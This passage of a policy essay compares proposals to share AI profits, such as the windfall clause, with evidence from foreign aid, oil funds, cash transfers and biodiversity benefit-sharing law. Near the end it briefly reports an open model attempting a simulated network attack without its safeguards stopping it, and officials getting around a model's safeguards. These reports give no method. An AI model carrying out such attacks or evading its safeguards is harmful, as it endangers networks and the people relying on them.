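Aid is measured as a percentage of GDP. In the version published in 2000, a was −0.02 and b was 0.19. Extra aid worth 1% of GDP was therefore associated with 0.36 percentage points more growth a year in a country with a policy score of 2, and practically none in a country with a score of 0. The result was very influential because it implied that donors should concentrate their money on well-run countries.

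Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003), in *New Data, New Doubts*, kept the equation but extended the data to 1997 and filled gaps in the earlier years, which increased the sample from 275 observations to 356. The estimate of b changed from 0.19 to −0.15 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that economists should be less confident that aid works under good policies, not that aid is ineffective.

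Burnside and Dollar (2004), in a reply also titled *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, traced the difference to eight added countries, especially Jordan, Papua New Guinea and Uganda. Jordan and Papua New Guinea had grown slowly despite fairly good policies and plenty of aid, while Uganda had grown well with poor policies. Burnside and Dollar still believed that policy mattered, partly because case studies supported that view. They may be right, but a rule for allocating billions of dollars should not depend on whether three countries are in the sample. *Aid, Policies, and Growth: Why So Much Confusion*, a retest with data up to 2013, found only weak support for the original result and confirmed that the answer changes with the countries and years included.

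Donors also tend to send more money to countries in trouble, which can make aid look harmful in a simple comparison. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by using an income threshold. Since 1987, the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for poor countries, has used this threshold to help decide which countries are eligible. In 2010 it was $1,175 per person. Other donors also tend to cut aid once a country crosses the threshold, but nothing else about the country changes abruptly at that point.

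Thirty-five countries crossed the threshold from below between 1987 and 2010, and their aid as a share of national income fell by about 59% on average. Galiani and colleagues used the change in these countries' growth to estimate that extra aid worth 1% of national income raises annual growth in income per person by about 0.35 percentage points. In a country with an average income of $1,000, $10 of aid per person would raise annual income per person by about $3.50. If the gain lasted, it would add up to more than the aid within three years.

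That is a good return, but it may not apply everywhere. All 35 countries had grown enough to cross the threshold, so they may have used aid unusually well. The method also measures only short-run effects. Among the other studies that Galiani and colleagues review, one found an effect of at most 0.2 percentage points and another found no significant effect. Aid probably raises growth modestly on average, but there is much less evidence that a fund could increase the effect by scoring countries' economic policies.

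### Common problems with aid

Donors often favour countries that are useful to them. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) followed countries as they joined and left the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members serve two-year terms. American aid to a country rose by 59% while it had a seat and fell back afterwards, although its needs are unlikely to have risen and fallen at the same times.

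Burnside and Dollar also found that when governments gave aid directly, their strategic interests overwhelmed any tendency to reward good policy. Aid through international bodies depended mostly on a country's income, population and policies. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the main donors and the EU's institutions, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukraine needed the money, but the donors also had an interest in the outcome of the war. A published formula, like the one drafted for the Cali Fund, leaves less room for favouritism.

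Aid can also replace money that a government would have spent anyway. If a donor pays for a clinic that the health ministry was about to build, the ministry can spend its own money on something else, which is what the donor has in effect paid for. Chunling Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated that for each dollar of health aid given to governments, those governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid (2012) found that this result depended on unreliable data and a few extreme observations, so the true size is uncertain. The freed money may still be useful, for example if it pays for schools. But a fund that reports how many clinics it built may greatly overstate how many exist because of it.

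Unpredictable payments make aid less valuable. A ministry that cannot count on next year's money will hesitate to hire nurses, and may be left with a half-built hospital if the money stops. Homi Kharas (2008), an economist at the Brookings Institution, estimated that volatility reduced the value of aid by 15% to 20%. At that rate, a fund distributing $10 billion a year would lose the equivalent of $1.5–2 billion a year to volatility alone.

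Many donors also run many small projects, each with its own meetings, accounts and inspections. Vietnam received 791 donor missions in 2005, more than two a day. Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman (2007) found that the quality of a country's civil service tended to deteriorate more when its aid was split among many donors. They suggested that donors competing for visible results hire the best officials away from the government and set up separate offices to run their projects. The burden is heaviest in countries with the least absorptive capacity, which often need the aid most. A new AI fund could add to this burden by requiring its own paperwork.

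Those separate offices also make it harder for citizens to hold their government to account, because a parliament cannot question how officials spend money that never appears in the budget. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that the share of aid recorded in recipients' national budgets fell from 61% in 2018 to 41%. In Zambia, the budget showed only 9% of the aid meant for the public sector when monitoring began. Donors have since agreed to share their spending plans with Zambia's finance ministry, and the government has agreed to report to parliament each year on the aid it receives.

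Putting aid through the budget may not be enough, because a government that relies on aid has less need to persuade its citizens to pay taxes. Simeon Djankov and colleagues (2008) examined 108 countries between 1960 and 1999 and estimated that high levels of aid lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy index by half a point to one point. Sam Jones and Finn Tarp (2016) later found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions overall, due mostly to aid aimed at improving governance. The harm is therefore not inevitable and may depend on what donors fund.

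### What countries did with oil money

Oil gives some governments a windfall without donors or aid projects. Nigeria earned about $350 billion (in 1995 dollars) from oil between 1965 and 2000. Over roughly the same period, the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36% to nearly 70%. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian (2003), who compiled these figures, blamed waste and corruption. They proposed that the government distribute the oil money directly to the public.

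Brazil provides a cleaner test, because its local governments receive royalties when companies find oil off their coast. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found that municipalities with oil reported spending much more on housing, schools, health and roads, but household surveys and other records showed little improvement in any of these. Some of the money reported as spent seems never to have reached the services.

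Other countries have done much better. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) found that natural resources slowed growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. Norway is the usual example of success. It puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests only abroad, which helps keep foreign money from driving up the currency and making other exports uncompetitive. The government may normally spend only the fund's expected real return, which it now estimates at 3% a year. The fund was worth more than $1 trillion when O'Keefe and colleagues cited it as a precedent for managing a windfall.

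Under Norway's rule, a fund that received a single payment of $488 billion could spend $14.6 billion a year indefinitely. This would solve most of the problem of volatility, but it would hold back most of the money for later. A poor family may need that money far more now than its descendants will in fifty years, especially if AI makes those descendants rich.

Norway's rules are also hard to copy without its institutions. The World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad on condition that Chad saved a tenth of certain oil revenues for future generations and spent most of the rest on priorities such as health and education. Oil began to flow in 2003. By early 2006, Chad had abolished the savings fund and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its lending, negotiated a new agreement and withdrew in 2008. Once Chad was earning oil revenue, the threat of losing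 World Bank loans mattered much less.

### Giving people cash

Cash payments to individuals avoid several of these problems, because they don't require a ministry to run a project and are harder for a government to offset than spending on a particular clinic. The evidence on them is also among the best in development economics, because researchers can choose at random who gets the money.

The most useful experiment for a very large fund is one by Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in a study area of 653 villages. The researchers randomly chose which villages would receive transfers, and varied how many villages in each area received them to see what happened to neighbours. In the areas that received the most, the transfers equalled more than 15% of local output, a far larger share than in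 most aid programmes.

About a year and a half later, recipients were consuming roughly 13% more than they would have without the transfers. Households that received nothing were also consuming about 13% more, mainly because recipients spent their money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar given increased local economic output by about $2.50, though with a wide margin of error. In a 2025 follow-up, members of the same team found that the transfers had cut infant deaths by nearly half.

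The small rise in prices matters because people often object that giving away large sums will only cause inflation. But shops and workshops in these villages probably had spare capacity, and they could buy goods from the rest of Kenya. A fund that paid everyone in a country at once might raise prices much more.

In another Kenyan experiment, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of paying transfers, again delivered by GiveDirectly, and compared the results with those in 100 villages that received nothing.

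| Payment to each adult | Villages |
|---|---|
| About $0.75 a day for 12 years | 44 |
| About $0.75 a day for 2 years | 80 |
| About $500 at once | 71 |

After about two years, people on the 12-year plan had received the same amount as those on the two-year plan, but had started more businesses and earned more from them. With ten more years of income ahead, they could take risks, and many pooled their payments in savings clubs whose members took turns receiving a large sum. The lump sum did at least as well as the 12-year plan. Overall, people did not work less, although some moved from wage labour to working for themselves.

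These are early results from a trial that will run until about 2030. They suggest that a credible promise of future payments is valuable in itself, which is another reason for a fund to save enough to keep its promises. The 12-year plan costs about $3,285 per adult, so the $1.35 billion that Nvidia would owe for a year under the windfall clause could pay for the whole plan for about 410,000 adults, before delivery costs.

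Cash has limits too. A household cannot use it to buy a road, a vaccination campaign or a working court, and it can be stolen before it reaches poor families. In 2022 GiveDirectly lost about $900,000 to a fraud in the Democratic Republic of Congo that involved some of its own staff. In 2024 GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's cash programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously thought, largely because of the benefits to neighbours. GiveWell still rated its leading health programmes more highly. A large fund could reasonably use both, choosing other programmes over cash only when they are likely to do more good for the same money.

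### The 0.7% target

A large fund can help only if the money arrives, and most rich countries still give less aid than the UN asked for. In October 1970 the General Assembly asked each of them to "exert its best efforts" to give at least 0.7% of its national product in aid by the middle of the decade. In 2025, only four of the 34 countries in the OECD's donor group gave that much: Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark. Together the 34 gave 0.26% of their national income. Meeting the target would have taken about $469 billion, or $295 billion more than they gave.

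The UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid has had some influence. Sweden and Norway have met it in most years since the 1970s, and campaigners elsewhere have used it to shame their governments. But nobody can make a country pay the shortfall. The United States never accepted the target. Britain reached it in 2013 and wrote it into law in 2015, then cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027. The law only requires a minister to explain to Parliament why the country missed the target.

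Aid was $215.1 billion in 2024, according to an OECD press release (2026). It fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the total decline. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%.

In June 2026 the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecast that aid would fall again in 2026, by 6.9%, and keep declining to 0.21% of donors' national income by 2028, on a slightly different measure from the 0.26% above. Aid for health could be 29% to 46% lower in 2026 than in 2024. Malawi relies on foreign money for about 60% of its health spending, and the OECD expects donor governments' direct health aid to the country to fall by about half over those two years. These cuts are a much larger shock than the ordinary volatility that Kharas studied.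 They also create a risk that donor governments will use any new AI fund as an excuse to cut further.

### How the AI reports would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a distributor to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to companies, but did not offer a full plan. They suggested limiting how much one country or one grant could receive, to reduce the damage from corruption, and guaranteeing every country a set amount, perhaps based on its population, to win political support. GovAI thought that a shared global fund might have more legitimacy than separate programmes run by companies or countries, and mentioned GiveDirectly as an organisation that could deliver cash. These suggestions address favouritism and theft better than the other problems. Neither report settles how to stop governments from cutting their own spending, donors from cutting their aid, or a new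 fund from overloading weak administrations. Volatility may be the most serious gap, because the windfall function would make payments change proportionally more than a company's profits. If profits fell from 2% of world output to 1%, the payment would fall by about 96%. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow one of their proposed distributors, the Windfall Trust, to invest for future beneficiaries, but set no rule for how much to save.

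## Did the authors of the AI proposals draw on this experience?

The AI proposals refer to very little of this experience. The three main papers on the windfall clause do not mention the CBD, the Nagoya Protocol, the Plant Treaty, the influenza framework or the law of the sea, even in their references. A 2023 review of possible AI institutions mentions the Nagoya Protocol only in passing. The windfall papers still contain several of the same lessons, which their authors worked out from tax law, charity law and game theory.

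Missing citations do not show what the authors had read or why they left it out. Some of the best evidence also came too late for them. GovAI's report describes AI as it stood in January 2025, a month before the Cali Fund opened and sixteen months before the CBD's Secretariat published its estimate of what governments had received. But the Plant Treaty had missed its fundraising target by the end of 2014, and Merck had left Costa Rica years before that without paying any royalties.

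### What the windfall papers cite

The 2020 report has 385 endnotes, most of them on American company law, automation and corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues describe, as precedents for the clause, companies that promised to give away a fixed share of their profits. In the 1960s and 1970s, members of an informal "5 percent club" gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. The food company Newman's Own gives all its profits to a foundation. Before its 2004 public offering, Google announced that it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits.

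These cases show that companies will sometimes commit themselves in advance. The report also cites an experiment by Christian Kellner and colleagues (2019), who found that people gave more when they promised part of a prize beforehand than when they were asked after winning it. But as corporate philanthropy, the payment is a gift, so the main legal question is whether directors may be that generous. The future beneficiaries of a windfall clause have no part in the bargain and no access to withhold, whereas a country under the CBD can refuse access until it gets acceptable terms.

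The income-tax model in O'Keefe and colleagues' 2019 paper drew attention to rates, thresholds and the incentive to keep earning, and it removed any need to trace profits to their sources. It also made the clause look easier to administer than it might be. A charity with a contract has much weaker powers than a tax office, which can demand a company's records and punish it for lying. In this respect, the charity's position is closer to Ethiopia's when it was waiting for a royalty statement.

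One of the 2020 report's precedents is much closer to biodiversity law. When American local governments subsidise a sports stadium, they sometimes include a "windfall clause" in the contract that gives the public a share if the owner later sells the team for a very large profit. The public receives the money because it helped to create the gain. O'Keefe and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their AI clause would discourage innovation. They argue that the public has paid for basic research, engineers' education and much of the infrastructure, so it seems appropriate for it to recover some of that investment.

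This is an argument for payment in return for a contribution, but under the clause, who contributed affects neither how much a company owes nor who receives the money. Starting from the stadium contracts instead of corporate giving would have meant asking which countries' universities, engineers and data had made the AI possible. The equivalent question has been a problem in biodiversity law since 1992.

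The 2021 modelling paper by Bova and colleagues has 38 references, mostly on AI races and game theory. The closest to development research is a paper on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The model's main precedent is the assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for something only if enough others promise too. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a version in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if the scheme fails, so people have a reason to sign even if they expect others to refuse.

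Assurance contracts are a good way to think about competitors who fear being the only one to pay, but they assume that someone can list the participants at the start. In an AI race, new companies could enter after the others had signed, and a clause that required unanimity could not take effect until they signed too. Treaties usually avoid this problem by taking effect after a set number of ratifications. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed 60, and reached that number without most of the countries that had seabed mining technology.

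### Precedents without their results

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023) reviewed proposals for international AI bodies in *International AI Institutions*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. They sorted the proposals into seven models, one of which covers distributing benefits and access. The usual examples of that model were Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries; the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. Maas and Villalobos also listed some bodies that AI researchers had rarely discussed, including the Nagoya Protocol's ABS Clearing-House and the Climate Technology Centre and Network.

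The suggestion was useful, but the review did not examine how well either had worked, although the gaps in the Protocol's checkpoints and the climate centre's funding were already on record. The Clearing-House is also an odd model for distributing benefits, because it is only a register of permits and other records. Benefits are supposed to be shared through the contracts, which a reader who looked up only the Clearing-House would miss.

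The windfall report has similar gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research on oil and mining companies to show that generosity can protect a company from political trouble. Lisa Laplante and Suzanne Spears (2008) argued for seeking the consent of communities near these companies' projects, and Ibironke Odumosu-Ayanu (2012) wrote about community development agreements in West Africa, in which companies promise benefits to local people. These agreements are a form of benefit-sharing, but the report uses them to explain what companies gain and does not examine whether the communities received what they were promised.

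Another endnote mentions a 2013 Indian law under which companies above certain thresholds are supposed to spend 2% of their average profits on social projects. This may be the closest large-scale precedent for a windfall clause. The study that the report cites, by Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018), found that companies covered by the law spent more overall, but large companies that had been spending over 2% reduced their spending. The report does not mention this result, which matters for the clause's 1% band because a signatory that already gave away 1% of its profits might cut its other donations by the amount it owed.

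The report is also selective in its examples of public funds. It cites Norway's oil fund and puts the total held by the world's sovereign wealth funds at more than $8 trillion, which shows that governments can save a windfall. It does not discuss countries where oil money disappeared or where the government abandoned its savings rules, as Chad's did.

Research on aid appears mainly in the argument over whether governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments favour their own citizens, citing a Congressional Research Service overview that put foreign aid at 1.2% of the American federal budget in 2016. They also quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who says that American public health experts consider $50,000 a good price for one extra year of healthy life, while a charity in a poor country may be able to provide the same for as little as $100.

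That 500-fold difference is a strong reason to spend the money abroad, and the report's evidence on choosing between charities is fairly good. But that evidence covers only small additions to existing programmes. The report doesn't include the research on what large sums do to a country's budget, civil service and politics.

### Vaccines and nuclear power

Researchers who designed international institutions for AI chose different precedents. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023) proposed a public-private partnership to widen access to AI, modelled partly on Gavi. They also mentioned IPBES, the scientific panel on biodiversity, but as a model for assessing evidence about AI.

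Gavi is an encouraging example because it has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. It pools donors' money, negotiates prices and expects countries to pay more as they grow richer. But a nurse can give a vaccine without knowing how to make it, so the comparison suits access to AI models better than teaching countries to build their own. Ho and colleagues recognised part of this problem, warning that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go much deeper than access and that a partnership would have to build absorptive capacity, which could be very expensive.

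The nuclear comparison is more common in proposals that exchange benefits for safety. In discussing why states might share AI, GovAI writes that "Grand Bargain"-style agreements have "been successful in other domains". Some scholars use the same phrase for the CBD, but GovAI's example is Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting the spread of weapons. GovAI takes the comparison from Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 coalition proposal.

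Atoms for Peace carried a danger that is mostly absent from biodiversity law, because what one country shares can help another build a weapon. Its results were mixed for the same reason. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The bargain may still have restrained other countries, since help often came with inspections. But calling it successful leaves out the evidence about weapons, which a designer of an AI version would need most.

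GovAI also cites Michel Justen's 2024 proposal, *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers strategic reasons for the United States to share its gains, such as discouraging other countries from racing to develop AI. This approach accounts for the giver's incentives, which the CBD's softer promises on technology did not. It also favours countries that could join a race over poor countries that could not.

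GovAI warns in a footnote that many technology projects under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology. The mechanism let rich countries count emission cuts they had paid for in developing countries towards their own targets. The warning fits the history of Article 16 well, but the footnote cites no source, so readers cannot tell how common such clauses were.

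### The same lessons from other fields

Enforcement is the clearest example of a lesson the AI proposals reached independently. O'Keefe and colleagues took their idea of an outsider with the right to sue the windfall's managers from a 1999 article about American charities by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The Plant Treaty had used a related arrangement since 2006. Its standard contract is between the provider and the recipient of seeds, and neither may have much reason to pursue a missing payment to the common fund, so the contract lets the FAO request information and start a dispute on behalf of the treaty's members.

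Manne's outsider watches the charity that spends the money, while the FAO watches the company that owes it. A windfall clause would need both kinds of oversight, and the Plant Treaty's contract could have supplied tested wording for overseeing the company. That contract is also one of the closest existing matches for the windfall clause itself, since a breeder agrees to pay a percentage of sales before anyone knows whether there will be a product.

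The windfall papers also anticipated the problem that later left the Cali Fund almost empty. In both the 2019 paper and the 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues list "competitiveness" among the features a windfall function should have, because signing must not put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Bova and colleagues then built their model around this problem. The Cali Fund did not exist yet, so neither group could have learned from it. They identified the problem by thinking about investors and races between AI companies, and they took it more seriously than the governments that set up a voluntary fund in Cali.

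O'Keefe and colleagues drew on corporate tax avoidance in their treatment of evasion. They compare a signatory that moves its profits to an affiliate that hasn't signed with an American company that escapes tax by moving its legal home abroad. They also discuss "nimble dividends", a rarely used exception in Delaware law that lets a company with no surplus pay shareholders out of recent profits. They suggest that the clause should require a signatory to meet its obligations before paying any such dividends. Users of genetic resources avoid their obligations in other ways, such as switching to another country's plants or to sequence data, but a drafter who had studied either tax avoidance or biodiversity law would know to define the duty broadly.

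GovAI likewise warns, without citing aid research at that point, that if a leading state promised benefits and then withdrew them, a country that had planned around them could end up more vulnerable than before. Homi Kharas's estimate of the cost of aid volatility would have given a rough idea of how large this harm could be. Elsewhere, GovAI does draw on the history of aid, citing rich countries' missed targets as a reason to doubt new promises.

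### Direct comparisons of AI with ABS

Very little work seems to compare AI with access and benefit-sharing in any detail. The closest arguments concern training data. In 2026, the South Centre asked governments to treat such data as a sovereign resource, much as Article 15 of the CBD treats genes.

GovAI comes close to the subject in a footnote on indigenous peoples, which mentions the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession in Canada and the Māori data sovereignty movement in New Zealand. Under both, a community should decide how others use data about its people, land and knowledge. GovAI also cites the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the right to self-determination. The declaration also covers indigenous peoples' rights over their seeds, medicines and genetic resources, but GovAI does not make that connection when it discusses self-determination.

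Some communities have gone ahead with their own contracts. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected hundreds of hours of recorded speech to train speech-recognition software, and licenses its data on the condition that Māori benefit. Legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya have written the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African datasets. It gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones, who are expected to share benefits with the communities the data came from.

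These licences work much like prior informed consent and mutually agreed terms. They are most useful for data that a company cannot easily get elsewhere, such as good recordings of a language with few speakers. They are much less useful for text already on the public internet, because a company may download it without ever asking for a licence.

People working on biodiversity have made a more direct connection by treating AI companies as users of genetic data, as Agata Makowska-Curran did in her estimate for the Cali Fund. But this covers only the companies' use of that data and leaves open whether they owe anything for the rest of their training data.

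## Where does the comparison between genetic resources and AI break down?

There is a good case for setting biodiversity law aside when designing ways to share AI's benefits. Many of the problems with ABS came from permits, tracing products to plants, and a search in which nearly every sample fails. A windfall clause needs neither permits nor tracing, and a few AI companies already have products that sell. Prices are also falling so quickly that people in poor countries may benefit without any scheme. AI can do serious harm if misused, which seeds rarely can. Designers of an AI scheme might therefore learn more from tax law or arms control than from biodiversity law and its $53 million in payments for plants and microbes.

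Much of this is correct, but some of the differences make AI's benefits harder to share, and one removes companies' main reason for paying for genetic resources.

### The right to refuse

A country with an unusual plant can refuse to let a company collect it, but most countries have nothing that an AI company needs their permission to use. This makes sharing easier in one way. Côte d'Ivoire could not process some requests for its genetic resources because it had no law for doing so, but it would not need one to receive a windfall payment.

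However, the right to refuse also gives a company a reason to pay. Manufacturers contribute to the influenza scheme because they need the network's viruses, and the scheme exists because Indonesia stopped sending samples.

In AI, the countries where the developers are based can refuse access to everyone else. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Businesses abroad had received no warning of the shutdown and usually had no claim under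 their contracts.

In 1992, the countries asking for a share of the benefits controlled genetic resources that companies wanted. Even so, they had little bargaining power. With AI, the position is reversed, and most countries would have even less.

### What countries could bargain with

Nobody has properly mapped what countries without an AI industry could use as leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij called for research on this, as did *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Some recent disputes suggest what might work.

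Training data is the closest equivalent to a genetic resource, and the South Centre wants countries to control it in a similar way. The news agency ANI tested part of this idea in India when it asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order against OpenAI for training on ANI's articles. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge refused in July 2026. The judge thought that requiring licences from many sources would make language models uneconomic, and that an order would particularly harm the models Indian companies were developing.

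The ruling was preliminary and depended on the facts of ANI's case. A government-led committee had proposed a different approach, in which developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed but would have to pay royalties. Owners would lose the right to refuse but gain a right to payment, which the Cali Fund does not provide. The royalties would go to publishers and other rights holders, however, so a country whose people publish little would gain little.

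*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) argues that countries that block the use of their data give up the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. Meta, which trains AI models, paid for the research, but the same worry influenced the Indian judge. A company may also leave. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from its Canadian services. Like DNA sequences, much of the text that developers want is already online, so a threat to withhold it is weak.

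Minerals have given some countries more bargaining power. After China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, the United States let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumed sales were part of the deal over magnets. But China refines most of the world's rare earths, and a country that only mines a metal is easier to replace.

Zambia's dispute with the United States over health funding is a more typical case, although it did not concern AI. Zambia objected when the United States requested medical data and tried to link the money to critical minerals. In October 2026 it agreed to a revised deal without the clauses on patient data and specimens (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*). Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, notes that Zambia is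 Africa's second-largest copper producer and got better terms than its neighbours. Copper may well have helped, but minerals did not secure acceptable terms for Zimbabwe, a major lithium producer, or Ghana, a major gold producer. Both rejected the American terms and will miss out on the funding, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026).

Countries with plentiful energy may also have leverage, because data centres need a lot of electricity. The United Arab Emirates used its energy and wealth to secure a huge computing campus with American chips. In return, it accepted security conditions and promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Few poor countries could match that offer. Those with only cheap power and land would compete with one another, much as countries where the same plant species grows do.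 A data centre also does little for local people if foreign customers use all its computing power.

A large market is probably the most useful asset for a country without its own leading developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that such countries can use their markets, regional influence and regulation to affect how companies deploy models. Italy did this in 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks and OpenAI added privacy information and age checks to restore access. After the American order of June 2026, Yadav's *The fable lesson* (2026) urged India to bargain with its market, the largest for AI outside the United States and China. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that India, South Korea and Singapore can also gain influence by delaying commitments and mediating between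 the two leading powers.

These countries have large markets or considerable technical ability. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes the opposite case, a country that hosts none of the computing and provides a small share of a company's sales. Such a country may have nobody to hold responsible, because the developer, the cloud provider and the local operator can each blame another. Small countries could negotiate as a bloc, but each would be tempted to accept a private offer, as would the members of Vogel's proposed cartel.

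Cooperation on safety gives leverage mainly to countries that could cause trouble. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear reactors, which were never completed. A country with no nuclear programme could not have made that bargain. Poor countries do better where protecting them also protects others. GovAI points out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit endangers everyone. Rich countries might likewise share AI that defends computer networks or detects disease outbreaks. This is a good reason to share particular tools, but it would not oblige anyone to share profits.

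### A few firms instead of thousands

Advanced AI is much more concentrated than the use of genetic resources. Governments have issued more than 24,000 permits under the Nagoya Protocol, and the Cali Fund could cover more than 21,000 companies. By contrast, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power for developing and running leading models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

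Because an AI scheme would cover only a small group of companies, it should avoid much of the work of finding users and checking what they do. An auditor could examine ten companies' accounts every year, but nobody can follow thousands of genetic samples through laboratories around the world. Companies in a small group can also see who has refused to pay, and this seems to have helped the influenza scheme.

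A scheme with few contributors depends on each of them. The Cali Fund would lose very little if one of 21,000 companies refused to pay, but a windfall clause might raise almost nothing if the most profitable AI company refused to sign. Only two governments could easily compel most of the important companies to pay, and both see AI as a source of national power.

Profits could also be less concentrated than the technology. The windfall function applies to each company separately, so the same total profit can produce very different payments. If one company earned $12 trillion in a year, it would owe about $2.2 trillion at the 2026 thresholds. If ten companies earned $1.2 trillion each, none would reach the 20% band, and together they would owe about $107 billion, a twentieth as much. Genetic resources do not raise this problem, because a royalty is due on a product however many companies share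 the market. Concentration makes a scheme cheaper to run, but the windfall clause would depend on profits staying concentrated.

### Counting total profit

Because the windfall clause bases payments on a signatory's total profit, nobody has to decide what share of a model's revenue came from Kenyan data labelling, Indian news articles or American university research. A signatory also cannot reduce its payments by using another country's data.

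This disadvantages the countries that might have a claim. Ethiopia can demand its royalty because it has a contract, while under the clause only the distributor would have a right to the money. In *Alternative Modality for Landmark Decision of UN Convention on Biodiversity* (2025), Vogel criticises biodiversity negotiators for separating access to genetic data from payment for it, which he thinks weakens providers' negotiating position. A windfall clause separates the two completely, so the people whose work went into the model would have nothing to withdraw if the payments stopped.

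The clause also doesn't settle what counts as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of all a company's subsidiaries, which stops it from hiding money in a low-tax country, but a company can also shift profits to a separate company through the prices it pays or charges. Suppose a signatory with $2 trillion in profit pays an extra $1 trillion for chips to a company that has not signed and has many of the same shareholders. Its windfall payment would fall from about $159 billion to less than $9 billion. Ethiopia's royalty on net profits has the same weakness, because the user of the genetic resource controls the costs subtracted from revenue.

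Counting all of a company's profits, including those that don't come from AI, may also discourage some companies from signing. A company that earns most of its money from advertising would owe a share of its advertising profits. It might reasonably object to paying more than a developer that earns as much from AI but has no other business.

Vogel proposes that countries in a benefit-sharing scheme charge a tariff on biotechnology imports from countries that have not joined, equal to the royalties the companies would otherwise have paid. Governments could similarly tax the local sales of AI companies that had not signed a windfall clause. This would reduce the advantage of refusing to sign, and the tax would depend on where the customers were rather than where the company booked its profit. But Canada's experience suggests this would be hard. In June 2025 it abandoned a 3% tax on large technology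 companies' digital revenue two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax.

The windfall clause removes the need for tracing but leaves much of the difficulty of measuring profit and reaching companies that refuse to take part.

### Technology that can do harm

Sharing some AI models carries a risk of misuse that few people worry about with wheat seed. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in a simulated attack on a company's network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed American models, tested with some safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

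Such risks can lead the government, rather than the company, to object to sharing, as with advanced chips. Anthropic wanted foreign customers for Fable, but the US government stopped it after officials reportedly found ways around the model's safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. The order did not at first exempt allied countries. A government in that position may refuse even a good price, so the incentives that might have persuaded a drug company would not help.

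Some benefits can be shared without the technology that produced them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also design poisons. A small group of vetted researchers could use it and make the resulting medicines widely available. The patients would benefit, though their countries would learn little about building such a tool. The paper treats wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it and wider distribution of its profits as separate aims that sometimes conflict.

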